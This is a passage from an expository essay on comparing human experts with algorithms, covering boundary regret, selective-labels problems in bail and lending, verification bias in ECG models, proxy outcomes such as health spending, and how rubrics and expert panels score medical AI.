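All three rules are more accurate than the doctors, but the most accurate one would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care, which no hospital would accept. Accuracy gives an unnecessary night in hospital the same weight as sending home someone who is bleeding badly, while the doctors clearly treated the second mistake as worse.

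The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions for the two patients changed nothing, usually because the doctors had admitted both. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed care. The doctors had made the right choice for both patients in 42 of these pairs and the wrong choice for both in 2. If they had known nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have had an even chance of being right in each pair, and the chance of being right in at least 42 of the 44 would have been less than one in ten billion.

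The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves them out, and the patient's records may too. If a hospital began to record such facts, a new score might capture what the doctors know, so the result does not prove that algorithms can't use this knowledge.

The result is also weaker because admission makes treatment more likely, and treatment counted as evidence that the patient needed care. If a doctor admitted one of two similar patients and sent the other home, the admitted patient might have been treated simply because he was there, while the other counted as not needing care if the bleeding stopped by itself. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment, which reduces the problem. Some of the 42 successes may still reflect the effect of admission rather than the doctors' foresight.

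In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, a later study, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) tried to identify in advance the cases in which a person's judgment will help. They compared how well three radiologists and eight leading algorithms detected a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the label. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung on 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30 percent, so their answers could not separate the real cases in this group from the false alarms. The radiologists' answers could, to some extent, and all three radiologists' answers correlated more strongly with the label than any algorithm's did.

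The error rates in the study imply that the group contained 106 real cases and 42 false alarms. The first radiologist recognised 18 of the false alarms but missed 17 of the real cases, so she got 107 X-rays right, compared with 106 for the algorithms. The third radiologist also got 107 right, and the second got only 97. All three had knowledge that the eight algorithms lacked, yet a hospital that let them overrule the algorithms on these X-rays would have gained at most one correct answer. Their opinions could be very useful if the hospital considered false alarms much worse than missed cases, but letting them overrule the algorithms would do harm if it considered missed cases worse.

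The algorithm was clearly more accurate than people on one task in the same study. People looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The best-trained group of people was right 67 percent of the time, and the algorithm was right 72 percent of the time. Within each set of photographs that the algorithm scored similarly, people's guesses still helped predict which teams had succeeded.

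### When extra knowledge changes the decision

A reviewer's knowledge is useful in practice only if it changes what somebody does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that tests like ExpertTest therefore measure the wrong thing for deciding whether to pay for human review. They propose measuring boundary regret, the expected loss from hearing the person's opinion but still taking the action that looked best on the model's estimate alone.

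Let *p* be the model's estimate of the chance of some outcome, and *a* the best action given *p*. The person's opinion changes the estimate to *p*ₕ. Then

boundary regret = (expected payoff of the best action at *p*ₕ) − (expected payoff of *a* at *p*ₕ)

If *a* is still the best action at *p*ₕ, the boundary regret is zero, however far the estimate has moved.

The bank can use this to decide whether its loan officer should interview applicants. As before, it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, so it lends when the chance of default is below about 14 percent. For an applicant with a 12 percent chance, the expected profit is 0.88 × $1,000 − 0.12 × $6,000 = $160, so without an interview the bank would lend.

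Suppose half of the interviews with such applicants go well and half go badly. The chance of default is 6 percent after a good interview and 18 percent after a bad one.

- After a good interview, lending has an expected profit of $580. The bank lends, as it would have done anyway, so the boundary regret is zero.
- After a bad interview, lending has an expected loss of $260. The bank does better to refuse and make nothing, so the boundary regret is $260.

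The average of the two is $130, which is exactly what the interview is worth, because the bank expects to make $290 per applicant with interviews (half of $580) and $160 without them. Shah and colleagues prove that the two calculations always agree when the list of actions is fixed. They agree because the updated estimates average out to the original one, as 6 and 18 percent average out to 12 percent. If the bank lends to everyone whatever the interviews show, its expected profit is still $160, so any gain has to come from the cases in which it changes its decision.

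Now suppose the bank can recover part of the money from the borrower's property, so that a default costs it only $3,000. The cut-off for lending rises to 25 percent, and the bank lends whether the interview goes well or badly, so the interview is worth nothing to it. The officer still knows as much about applicants, and her opinion still improves the Brier score from 0.1056 to 0.1020. With enough loans, ExpertTest would detect her knowledge under either set of costs.

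Shah and colleagues found the same effect in chest X-rays from the public collection used in the study of collapsed lungs. They paired one classifier with each of five radiologists on five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. They used the majority view of the other four radiologists as the label, and varied how much each kind of correct answer was worth. For each combination, they calculated the correlation across X-rays between how much the radiologist's opinion improved the classifier's estimate and how much boundary regret it produced. They also looked at the tenth of cases in which the radiologist and classifier disagreed most.

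| What counts for more | Treat if the chance of disease is above | Average correlation | Strongest disagreements that would change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct answers count equally | 1/2 | +0.48 | 11% |
| Finding disease counts five times as much | 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| Clearing a healthy patient counts five times as much | 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

When both correct answers counted equally, the radiologists' opinions often moved the estimate across the cut-off, and the opinions that improved the estimate most also tended to be the most valuable. When clearing healthy patients counted five times as much, the classifier's estimates were rarely near the cut-off of 5/6. In 18 of the 25 combinations, none of the radiologist's opinions would have changed the best action for any X-ray, so the average correlation in that row comes from the other seven.

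The researchers also compared ways to choose which X-rays a hospital should send to a radiologist if it can send only one in ten. With equal payoffs, choosing by expected boundary regret raised the average payoff by 0.088. Choosing the X-rays nearest the cut-off raised it by 0.074, and choosing those on which the radiologist would add the most information raised it by 0.046, little better than the 0.039 from choosing at random. When clearing healthy patients counted most, none of these methods raised it by more than about 0.003.

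A hospital therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can decide which cases need review. If it gets this wrong, it may review entirely the wrong cases. The researchers ranked X-rays twice, first giving both correct answers equal weight and then giving five times as much weight to finding disease. The top fifths of the two rankings had no X-rays in common.

The size of these effects may not carry over to a strong system, because the classifier in this study was weak. With equal payoffs, the average payoff is the share of correct answers. Reviewing half the X-rays raised that share by 33 percentage points, so the classifier alone can have been right at most about two-thirds of the time. The mathematical point holds for strong systems too, but a better classifier with different estimates could give a very different table.

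Boundary regret also measures the most a hospital could gain from a reviewer, and the actual gain may be smaller. The calculation assumes that somebody correctly combines the person's opinion with the model's estimate, which people did badly in the hotel experiment. Errors in the estimates can also make the result inaccurate. In some simulations, a systematic error made the method find value in between 23 and 51 percent of cases that had none.

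The method may undervalue people, though, because it covers only actions already on the list. A loan officer who learns that an applicant earns most of his income in summer might suggest larger payments in July and smaller ones in January. If the bank's list contains only "lend" and "refuse", the calculation leaves out the value of her suggestion.

### Keeping a reviewer on a task with labels

If a bank's scoring model is more accurate than its loan officers, the bank has good reason to expect that letting them overrule the model on any application will lower accuracy. But it can keep the officers involved without giving them the final say on every application.

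Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in their 2024 sample that divided the work between people and AI in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI then used to assess patients. The AI's assessments were 93 percent accurate with these corrections and 87 percent accurate without them, compared with 75 percent for the therapists alone. In another, an AI classified the images it was likely to get right and passed people those they were likely to classify better. Together they were 84 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for the AI alone and 67 percent for people alone. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries people wrote by themselves.

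Three experiments are very few, but in two of them people improved the AI's accuracy even though they were less accurate than the AI alone. A newer analysis of generative AI by the same researchers also links a division of labour to better results, although it cannot show that the division caused them. The method in Alur and colleagues' study of radiologists similarly treats a person's opinion as one more input. Among cases that the algorithms cannot tell apart, the weight given to the opinion depends on how much it has helped in the past, and is zero where it has not helped. This fits Dawes's finding that experts are better at noticing relevant facts than at combining them.

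The bank could ask its officers to record what they learn in interviews and let the model combine it with its other data. It could also interview only applicants near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 14 percent, an interview would change the decision on an applicant with a 2 percent chance of default only if it showed the risk to be seven times as high. If the interviews cost more than they bring in, the bank has a good case for dropping them.

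Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that average accuracy can still be the wrong test for a reviewer who prevents rare but very expensive mistakes. Suppose a loan officer wrongly refuses 40 sound loans in a year, which costs the bank $40,000 in profit, but also stops one fraudulent loan that would have cost it $100,000. She has made the bank's decisions less accurate but left it $60,000 better off. However, a bank sees few frauds of that size, so it may take many years to learn whether she is good at catching them or was lucky once.

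Even for ordinary loans, the bank cannot do these calculations in full because it does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Those applicants include many of the people about whom the officers and the model disagree.

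## Comparing people and algorithms when some outcomes are never observed

Courts and employers, like a bank that refuses loans, are missing some outcomes from their records, because a defendant in jail cannot fail to appear for trial and a rejected candidate has no job record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which someone's decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. It casts doubt on the third claim in the argument from accuracy, that the bank can measure the score fairly.

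Outcomes are missing for only some disagreements between people and algorithms. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a microlender. When the loan officers had made a loan that the model would have refused, the model's forecast was easy to check because the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. When the officers had refused a loan that the model would have made, the forecast couldn't be checked because there was no repayment record.

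### What a model learns from approved cases

Let *X* be an applicant's record, let *Y* be 1 if he would default on a loan, and let *D* be 1 if an officer approved him, so that a label exists. A bank that wants to score every applicant needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the default rate among all people with a given record. That rate has two parts:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1) × P(*D* = 1 | *X*) + P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 0) × P(*D* = 0 | *X*)

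The bank's files supply every term on the right except P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 0), the default rate among the people it refused. A model trained on those files therefore estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1). De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this estimate describes people an expert has already selected, rather than all applicants.

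The applicants with a 12 percent chance of default had a 6 percent risk after a good interview and an 18 percent risk after a bad one. If the officers lent only to those who interviewed well, the files show a default rate of 6 percent, and the model will predict 6 percent for everyone with that record. If the bank then drops the interviews and lends to all of them, twice as many will default as the model predicted. A bank with a cut-off of 10 percent, set to account for the borrower's hardship, would be lending to people it ought to refuse.

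More data of the same kind does not help. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show that as labelled cases accumulate, the error rate measured on them converges to the rate for the labelled population, which may differ from the rate for everyone. If the officers had used only the record, approved and refused applicants with the same record would be alike. The bank could then correct the error rate by weighting the approved applicants to match the mix of records among all applicants, provided that some applicants with each kind of record were approved. But an officer who used only the record would have nothing to add to the model. An officer is worth consulting because of her unrecorded knowledge, but that knowledge also affects whom she approves, so the outcomes of approved applicants are a biased guide to those of refused applicants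 with the same record.

Some records have no labels at all. De-Arteaga and her co-authors give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model can still score such a person, but only by extrapolating from defendants accused of other crimes.

### How much the unknown cases can matter

Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 60 of them fail to appear in court. An algorithm would also release 600, but not all the same people.

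| Who would release them | Defendants | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm | 500 | 40 |
| Judge only | 100 | 20 |
| Algorithm only | 100 | unknown |
| Neither | 300 | unknown |

The judge's failure rate is 10 percent. The algorithm's is (40 + *k*) / 600, where *k* is the number of people who would have failed among the 100 whom the judge jailed but the algorithm would release. Its rate therefore ranges from 6.7 percent, if none of them would have failed, to 23.3 percent, if all of them would have. It is lower than the judge's only if *k* is less than 20. The 300 people in the last row don't affect the comparison, because the judge and the algorithm treat them identically.

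Estimating *k* from the records of released defendants could be wrong, because the judge may have jailed these 100 for something she saw in court. If they would have failed at the same 12 percent rate as released defendants with similar records, the algorithm would have 52 failures and beat the judge. But if she had a good reason to jail them and 25 would have failed, the algorithm would have 65 failures and lose.

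The comparison should also count people who were jailed but would have appeared. If jailing one of them is *ℓ* times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear, the algorithm's weighted error total minus the judge's is (1 + *ℓ*) × (*k* − 20), so the break-even point is still *k* = 20. In general, as D'Amour explains, the gap between the best and worst cases for an untried system is (1 + *ℓ*) times the share of cases that it would accept and people refused. Here that share is 10 percent, so with *ℓ* = 1 the gap is 20 errors per hundred defendants. That is a very wide range, given that the judge and the algorithm agree on 80 percent of the defendants.

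### Strict and lenient judges

One judge may jail a defendant whom another might have released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method called contraction that relies on this difference between judges.

Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a more lenient judge gets another 1,000 defendants. She releases 900, and 120 of them fail to appear. The algorithm would release 600 of the same 1,000. The judge released 570 of those 600, and 45 of them failed to appear. The outcome is now unknown for only 30 of the defendants the algorithm would release, so its failure rate must be between 7.5 and 12.5 percent.

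Contraction removes the last 30 by never letting the algorithm release anyone the lenient judge jailed. It starts with the 900 people she released and jails those the algorithm rates as riskiest until 600 are left. All 600 have labels. If 50 of them failed, the failure rate is 8.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for the strict judge, who released the same number of people.

The method requires the two judges to see comparable defendants, which random assignment provides. It also tests an algorithm working after the lenient judge rather than alone. She has already removed 100 people, perhaps for good reasons that are not on file, and the algorithm benefits from her decisions. A good result is therefore better evidence for using an algorithm alongside a lenient judge than for replacing her with one.

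Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions in New York City, partly by using the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges. In a policy simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the policy could also reduce racial disparities. However, a policy that jails the same number of people but chooses them differently has to release some whom the judges jailed, so the estimates rest partly on people like the 100 in the third row of the table.

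Judges also differ from one another. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The true share may be much higher, but the finding is still about some judges, and a court could respond by helping or retraining them.

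Could strict and lenient judges reveal the failure rate among all defendants, including those whom nobody released? Chen and colleagues show when they can. With two judges, their formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases:

(120 − 60) / (900 − 600) = 20 percent

Treating this as the rate for everyone requires assuming that anything the judges notice beyond the record that predicts failure does not affect how much more likely the lenient judge is to release someone. In the example, the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release must be about as risky as defendants in general. That seems unlikely, since the extra people a lenient judge releases are presumably borderline cases, and Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong. Without that assumption, the lenient judge's figures show only that between 12 and 22 percent of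 all defendants would fail if released, depending on how many of the 100 she jailed would have failed. The strict judge's figures alone would allow anything from 6 to 46 percent.

Even the more modest reading, that 20 percent is the failure rate among the extra 300 people, assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. That may not be true if, for example, one judge is easier on theft and the other on drugs. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) models judges who have different prior beliefs and read evidence differently, and examines how these differences can violate even a weaker version of the assumption, which only has to hold on average across judges.

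### Borrowing labels from experts, or doing without them

When experts refuse nearly every case of a certain kind, comparing the experts with each other provides no outcomes to use as labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest using the experts' decision as the label in those cases. They tried this on calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the county learns whether a child later had to leave home only if a call worker decided to investigate. They used only the first call about each child.

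In one test, the researchers altered the data so that the workers were right about every call they confidently dismissed. A model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, but its results on the investigated calls did not show this. On the real data the method made little difference, because few dismissals were predictable enough to count as confident.

The method assumes that experts who agree are correct. They may instead share a mistake or a prejudice, and De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) warn in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that the observed data cannot show whether they do. The method may well produce a safer model, but because of this assumption it cannot be used to test whether experts or algorithms are more accurate.

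The other approach is to assume nothing about the missing labels and see what can still be concluded, which is sometimes a good deal. Suppose judges released 70 of 100 defendants with identical records, and 60 of those 70 failed to appear. Depending on what the other 30 would have done, between 60 and 90 of the 100 would fail to appear if released. If both kinds of error count equally, a rule that releases the whole group is wrong at least 60 times and a rule that jails the whole group is wrong at most 40 times, so the second rule makes fewer errors whatever the missing labels are.

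*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this reasoning to accuracy and fairness together. The researchers test whether an algorithm already in use could be among the best available under some possible set of values for the missing labels. If it could not, they construct a single replacement that, under every possible set, is more accurate for both of two groups, such as two races, and no less fair. They measure fairness by how similar the two groups' decision rates are. This work matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a company that reports accuracy only on observed outcomes may overstate it. The bounds can still be too wide to decide anything, as they were for the judge and the algorithm with 100 unknown cases.

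### A randomised trial of bail advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that narrows the bounds without letting an algorithm make any of the decisions. For each arrested person, a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. A risk score calculated from age and criminal history was used to recommend one or the other. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The researchers analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

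The trial could not measure needless cash bail directly, because nobody knows how a person who had to pay would have behaved without that condition. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Apart from chance differences, the cases where the judge sees the recommendation and the cases where she does not contain the same share of people who would behave well if released without cash bail. If she releases ten more of these people per thousand when she sees the recommendation, she must be demanding cash from ten fewer. The trial can therefore measure the change in needless bail without measuring its level. This works only if arrested people do not learn whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might affect how they behave, and if her decision in one case does not depend on what she saw in another.

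Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. The researchers then asked how accurate the recommendation would have been alone, which the trial did not test. In the 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, she disagreed with it 284 times. In 195 of those, she released someone for whom it advised cash bail, so the researchers know what happened after release. In the other 89, she imposed cash bail where it advised release, so they don't know what would have happened if she had released the person. Because only these 89 outcomes are missing, the bounds on the recommendation's accuracy are fairly tight.

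They found that following the algorithm's recommendations alone would have led to needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. For new violent crime, the recommendations also had a significantly higher total error rate than the judge's decisions, even after allowing for the outcomes that were never observed. A large language model they tested in the same way also did worse than the judge.

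This does not contradict the New York results, because the two studies tested different things. The recommendation was cash bail in 36 percent of those 943 cases, and the judge required it in 25 percent, while only 5 percent of all the cases involved a new violent crime. When both kinds of error count equally and the outcome is that rare, a stricter rule will almost inevitably make more errors. The trial is good evidence against following the recommendation as it stood, but it does not show that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Kleinberg and colleagues tested that ability by holding the jailing rate fixed.

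Researchers can also use a trial to combine the outcomes observed under two groups of decision-makers. Suppose a bank randomly divides its applicants between cautious and generous loan officers, and an algorithm would approve 600 applicants in each half. The cautious officers approved 500 of their 600, and 460 repaid while 40 defaulted. The generous officers approved 540 of theirs, and 450 repaid while 90 defaulted. The two sets of 600 differ only by chance, so in each of them at least 460 would repay and at least 90 would default. The algorithm would therefore have between 90 and 140 defaults in each group of 600. The cautious officers' files alone would give a range of 40 to 140, and the generous officers' files alone would give 90 to 150.

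The bank can measure the default rate more directly by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With a profit of $1,000 on each good loan and a loss of $6,000 on each bad one, it would lose about $200,000 on 500 such loans if a fifth of the borrowers defaulted, but it would then know their default rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. A court could not reasonably run the same test, because it would have to release a random sample of the people its judges consider dangerous.

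### Patients whom doctors did not test

Medical researchers know a form of this problem as verification bias. When doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they already suspect have the disease, a study of those patients misjudges the accuracy of a cheaper test. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this bias in 1983. A recent study of heart patients shows that it can even reverse a model's ranking, not just exaggerate the model's accuracy.

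Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The ECGs came from emergency department patients who went on to cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers measured success as the probability that a model ranks a random patient who received either treatment above a random patient who did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77.

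The researchers then applied the same models to 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They used serious cardiac events in the next 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease. The models scored between 0.38 and 0.48, which is worse than guessing.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 1,000 have abnormal ones. Doctors test most of the patients with abnormal ECGs. They test a patient with a normal ECG only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result.

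| ECG | Patients with disease | Patients tested | Disease among tested | Disease among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 of 1,000 | 80 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 920 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 200 of 1,000 | 900 | 180 of 900 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that, in that group, disease is more common with a normal ECG than with an abnormal one, although the opposite is true among untested patients. For any ECG result, the odds of disease among tested patients equal the odds among all patients, multiplied by the chance that doctors test a sick patient and divided by the chance that they test a healthy one. With a normal ECG, those chances are 40 in 50 and 40 in 950, so the odds are 19 times higher among tested patients, at 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 19.

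If this explanation is right, the reversal should be worst for diseases that ECGs often fail to show, and Schubert and colleagues found that it was. They trained more models on patients in Chongqing, China, and applied them to the same untested American patients. Models trained to recognise heart attacks scored between 0.68 and 0.71, but one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. Among the tenth of patients the angina model rated safest, 34.3 percent had a serious cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7 percent of the tenth it rated riskiest.

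The comparison is imperfect, because some cardiac events are unrelated to a missed diagnosis, and the tested and untested patients were scored on different outcomes. But the first three models also did worse than guessing at predicting deaths among the untested. In a simulation, the researchers tried to correct the problem by giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested ones, but this worked only when the weights also reflected the other information that had prompted the doctors to test. Hospitals often do not record that information in a form that a model can use.

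The study shows that a model's score of 0.77 among patients whom doctors chose to test does not justify a hospital letting the model choose whom to test. It did not test whether doctors would have ranked the untested patients better.

### Decisions with few comparable cases

All of these remedies require hundreds of similar cases and a short list of actions, each of which people have taken many times. Bail and lending decisions mostly meet those conditions, but the decisions of an AI agent that runs a whole lending business do not. Suppose the agent's strategy for the year consists of ten choices, such as which region to enter and how much to borrow, with three options for each. The owners will see the result of only one of the 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible strategies.

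If a human manager would have chosen a different plan, its outcome is never observed, as with a defendant whom no judge has ever released. The bounds on the profit it would have made are as wide as the range of profits that anyone considers possible. Other lenders may have tried similar plans, but nobody assigned those plans at random, and a firm that expands quickly may have been in better shape to begin with. The problem is worse for governments. A country that raises its retirement age cannot observe what would have happened if it had left the age alone, and the few countries that did leave it alone differ in many other ways.

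The outcomes of some parts of a strategy can be measured. The lending business could send two versions of a letter to randomly chosen late payers and count the payments, and a government could try a benefit in 50 towns chosen at random. Such trials are well worth running, and an agent might do better than people in most of them. But the parts interact. For example, a gentle letter may work only on customers who pay a low interest rate. A trial of letters also cannot show whether the business should have lent to those customers at all.

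None of this favours human managers, who have no better record of how the strategies they rejected would have worked out. An AI agent may be a much better strategist than they are, but its owners could not learn that from the kind of accuracy score that Meehl and his successors compared. Most of the choices that matter have no recorded outcome against which to score either the agent or the managers.

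## When the measure of success is not the result that matters

Complete records can still mislead if they record the wrong outcome. A lender learns within two years whether a borrower has defaulted. A doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent strokes may wait ten years for the result, and will never know which patients would have stayed well without it. When outcomes are this slow or hard to define, researchers usually score performance on a proxy instead. The fourth claim in the argument from accuracy is that these scores track what people care about. Medicine is a good field for testing this claim because AI systems now beat doctors on many proxies.

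### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals use algorithms to choose patients for programmes of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but illness is hard to reduce to one number, so its developers trained it to predict each patient's medical spending.

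The algorithm predicted spending well for both Black and white patients, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above a cutoff. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. In the hospital's records, spending on Black patients was also about $1,800 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get care.

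A simple model shows why better predictions would not have helped. Let a patient's spending be

spending = need × access

where access is the share of the patient's needs that leads to treatment. Someone with a need of 10 and access of 0.6 has spending of 6, while someone with a need of 8 and access of 0.9 has spending of 7.2. An algorithm that predicts spending perfectly will put the healthier person first every time.

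The researchers worked with the manufacturer to train a version that predicted a mix of health and spending, which shrank the racial gap in illness at a given score by 84 percent. Doctors at the hospital could enrol patients on their own judgment, but they had corrected only a small part of the gap. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health, which testing accuracy on spending would not have required.

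### The case for AI doctors

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a version of the argument from accuracy. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy. He and his co-authors reviewed studies published since January 2024 and concluded that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks:

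1. getting medically relevant information from patients;
2. listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms;
3. choosing diagnostic tests;
4. prescribing treatment that follows guidelines;
5. managing chronic diseases.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the results of four studies that the essay relies on.

| Test | AI | Physicians | What counted as success |
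|---|---|---|---|
| 159 simulated consultations | 97% | 50% | A favourable rating from expert physicians for drawing out the patient's complaint |
| 377 complex cases | 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases | Naming the correct final diagnosis first |
| 56 difficult cases | About four times as many correct as the physicians | – | Reaching the correct diagnosis on a budget of $8,000 |
| Insulin dosing in type 2 diabetes | 15 days | More than 56 days | Median time to the best dose |

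The authors then argue that a physician who checks a better system will make its results worse. They rely mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and add a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. They offer two explanations. People, especially highly trained experts, tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. Physicians may also lose skills they no longer practise, as seems to have happened to some endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

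The authors predict that better autonomous AI will probably be ready for real cognitive work "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that AI still behaves unpredictably in some adversarial tests. They also acknowledge that physicians matched or beat it in a few recent studies, including one on diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder. They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical work that robots cannot yet do alone.

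Three of the four authors have business interests in the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's central claim plausible, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a reason to check which studies the authors chose and how they interpreted them, but they don't affect whether the studies' results are correct.

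The studies differ in how closely their measures relate to patients' health. In the two sets of difficult cases, each case had a known final diagnosis to check answers against, and the AI's lead is very large. But someone had already gathered and written up the facts of each case. In the study with the $8,000 budget, the physicians also had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so they may have done worse than they would have in a hospital.

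The insulin trial is the only one of the four that treated patients, though it had just 16 in each group. It measured how soon patients reached the right dose, which is still two steps from what matters to them. Reaching that dose sooner should bring blood sugar under control sooner, and lower blood sugar should mean less damage to the eyes, kidneys and heart years later. The second step can fail. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reported on more than 10,000 patients at high risk of heart disease, randomly assigned to standard or intensive treatment. Intensive treatment lowered blood sugar further, but 257 patients on it died, compared with 203 on standard treatment. That trial aimed for unusually low blood sugar, so it does not suggest that the AI's dosing was harmful, but it does show that a system can do better on the measure while patients do worse.

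### Rubrics and panels

The 159 consultations had no standard label for a well-taken medical history. Actors played the patients, and expert physicians rated how well the language model and the doctors had questioned them. The figures of 97 and 50 percent are therefore shares of favourable ratings. The model's advantage was sizable and extended to other parts of the history, such as patients' medications (68 percent against 45). But the consultations took place by text chat, which is normal for a language model and unusual for a doctor.

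A rubric makes such opinions more consistent by breaking them into a checklist. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) uses criteria written by 262 physicians to score answers in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and another AI model checks which ones an answer meets. The score is

score = points earned / highest possible points

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance, 4 for asking about other symptoms, 4 for explaining the likely causes and 2 for avoiding jargon. A short answer that tells her in plain words to call an ambulance gets 12 of 20 points, or 60 percent. A thorough answer in plain words that never mentions an ambulance gets 10, or 50 percent. If the rubric's writers had given the ambulance only 5 points, the short answer would score 47 percent and the thorough one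 67 percent. The ranking of the same two answers therefore depends on the writers' view of what matters most, much as the bank's cut-off for lending depended on whose losses it counted.

Experts also disagree about individual answers, and researchers often settle this by taking the majority view as correct. That can give odd results. Imagine a panel of three doctors who answer yes-or-no questions, each of whom is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Their majority is right with probability

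0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now compare an AI that always gives the same answer as the panel's majority with two doctors who are not on the panel.

| | Agrees with the panel | Is actually right |
|---|---|---|
| AI that matches the majority | 100% | 90% |
| Doctor who is never wrong | 90% | 100% |
| Ordinary doctor | 74% | 80% |

When both are scored against the panel, the AI looks more accurate than a doctor who never makes a mistake. This scoring still ranks the AI correctly above the ordinary doctor, so it is useful for comparing a good system with typical performance. It becomes unreliable when a system or a person is better than the experts who provide the labels, a situation Emanuel and his co-authors expect in medicine. It could then underrate a superior AI as easily as a superior doctor.

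Every question in this example has a right answer that somebody might eventually find out, but some medical disagreements have no such answer. Three doctors may agree on an 85-year-old's chance of surviving an operation and still disagree about whether she should have it, because they differ on how much pain and time in hospital a few more months are worth. A system that gives the same recommendation as two of them is "more accurate" only in the sense that it matches what most of this panel would do, and the patient might reasonably side with the third.

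### Patients who tell their own stories

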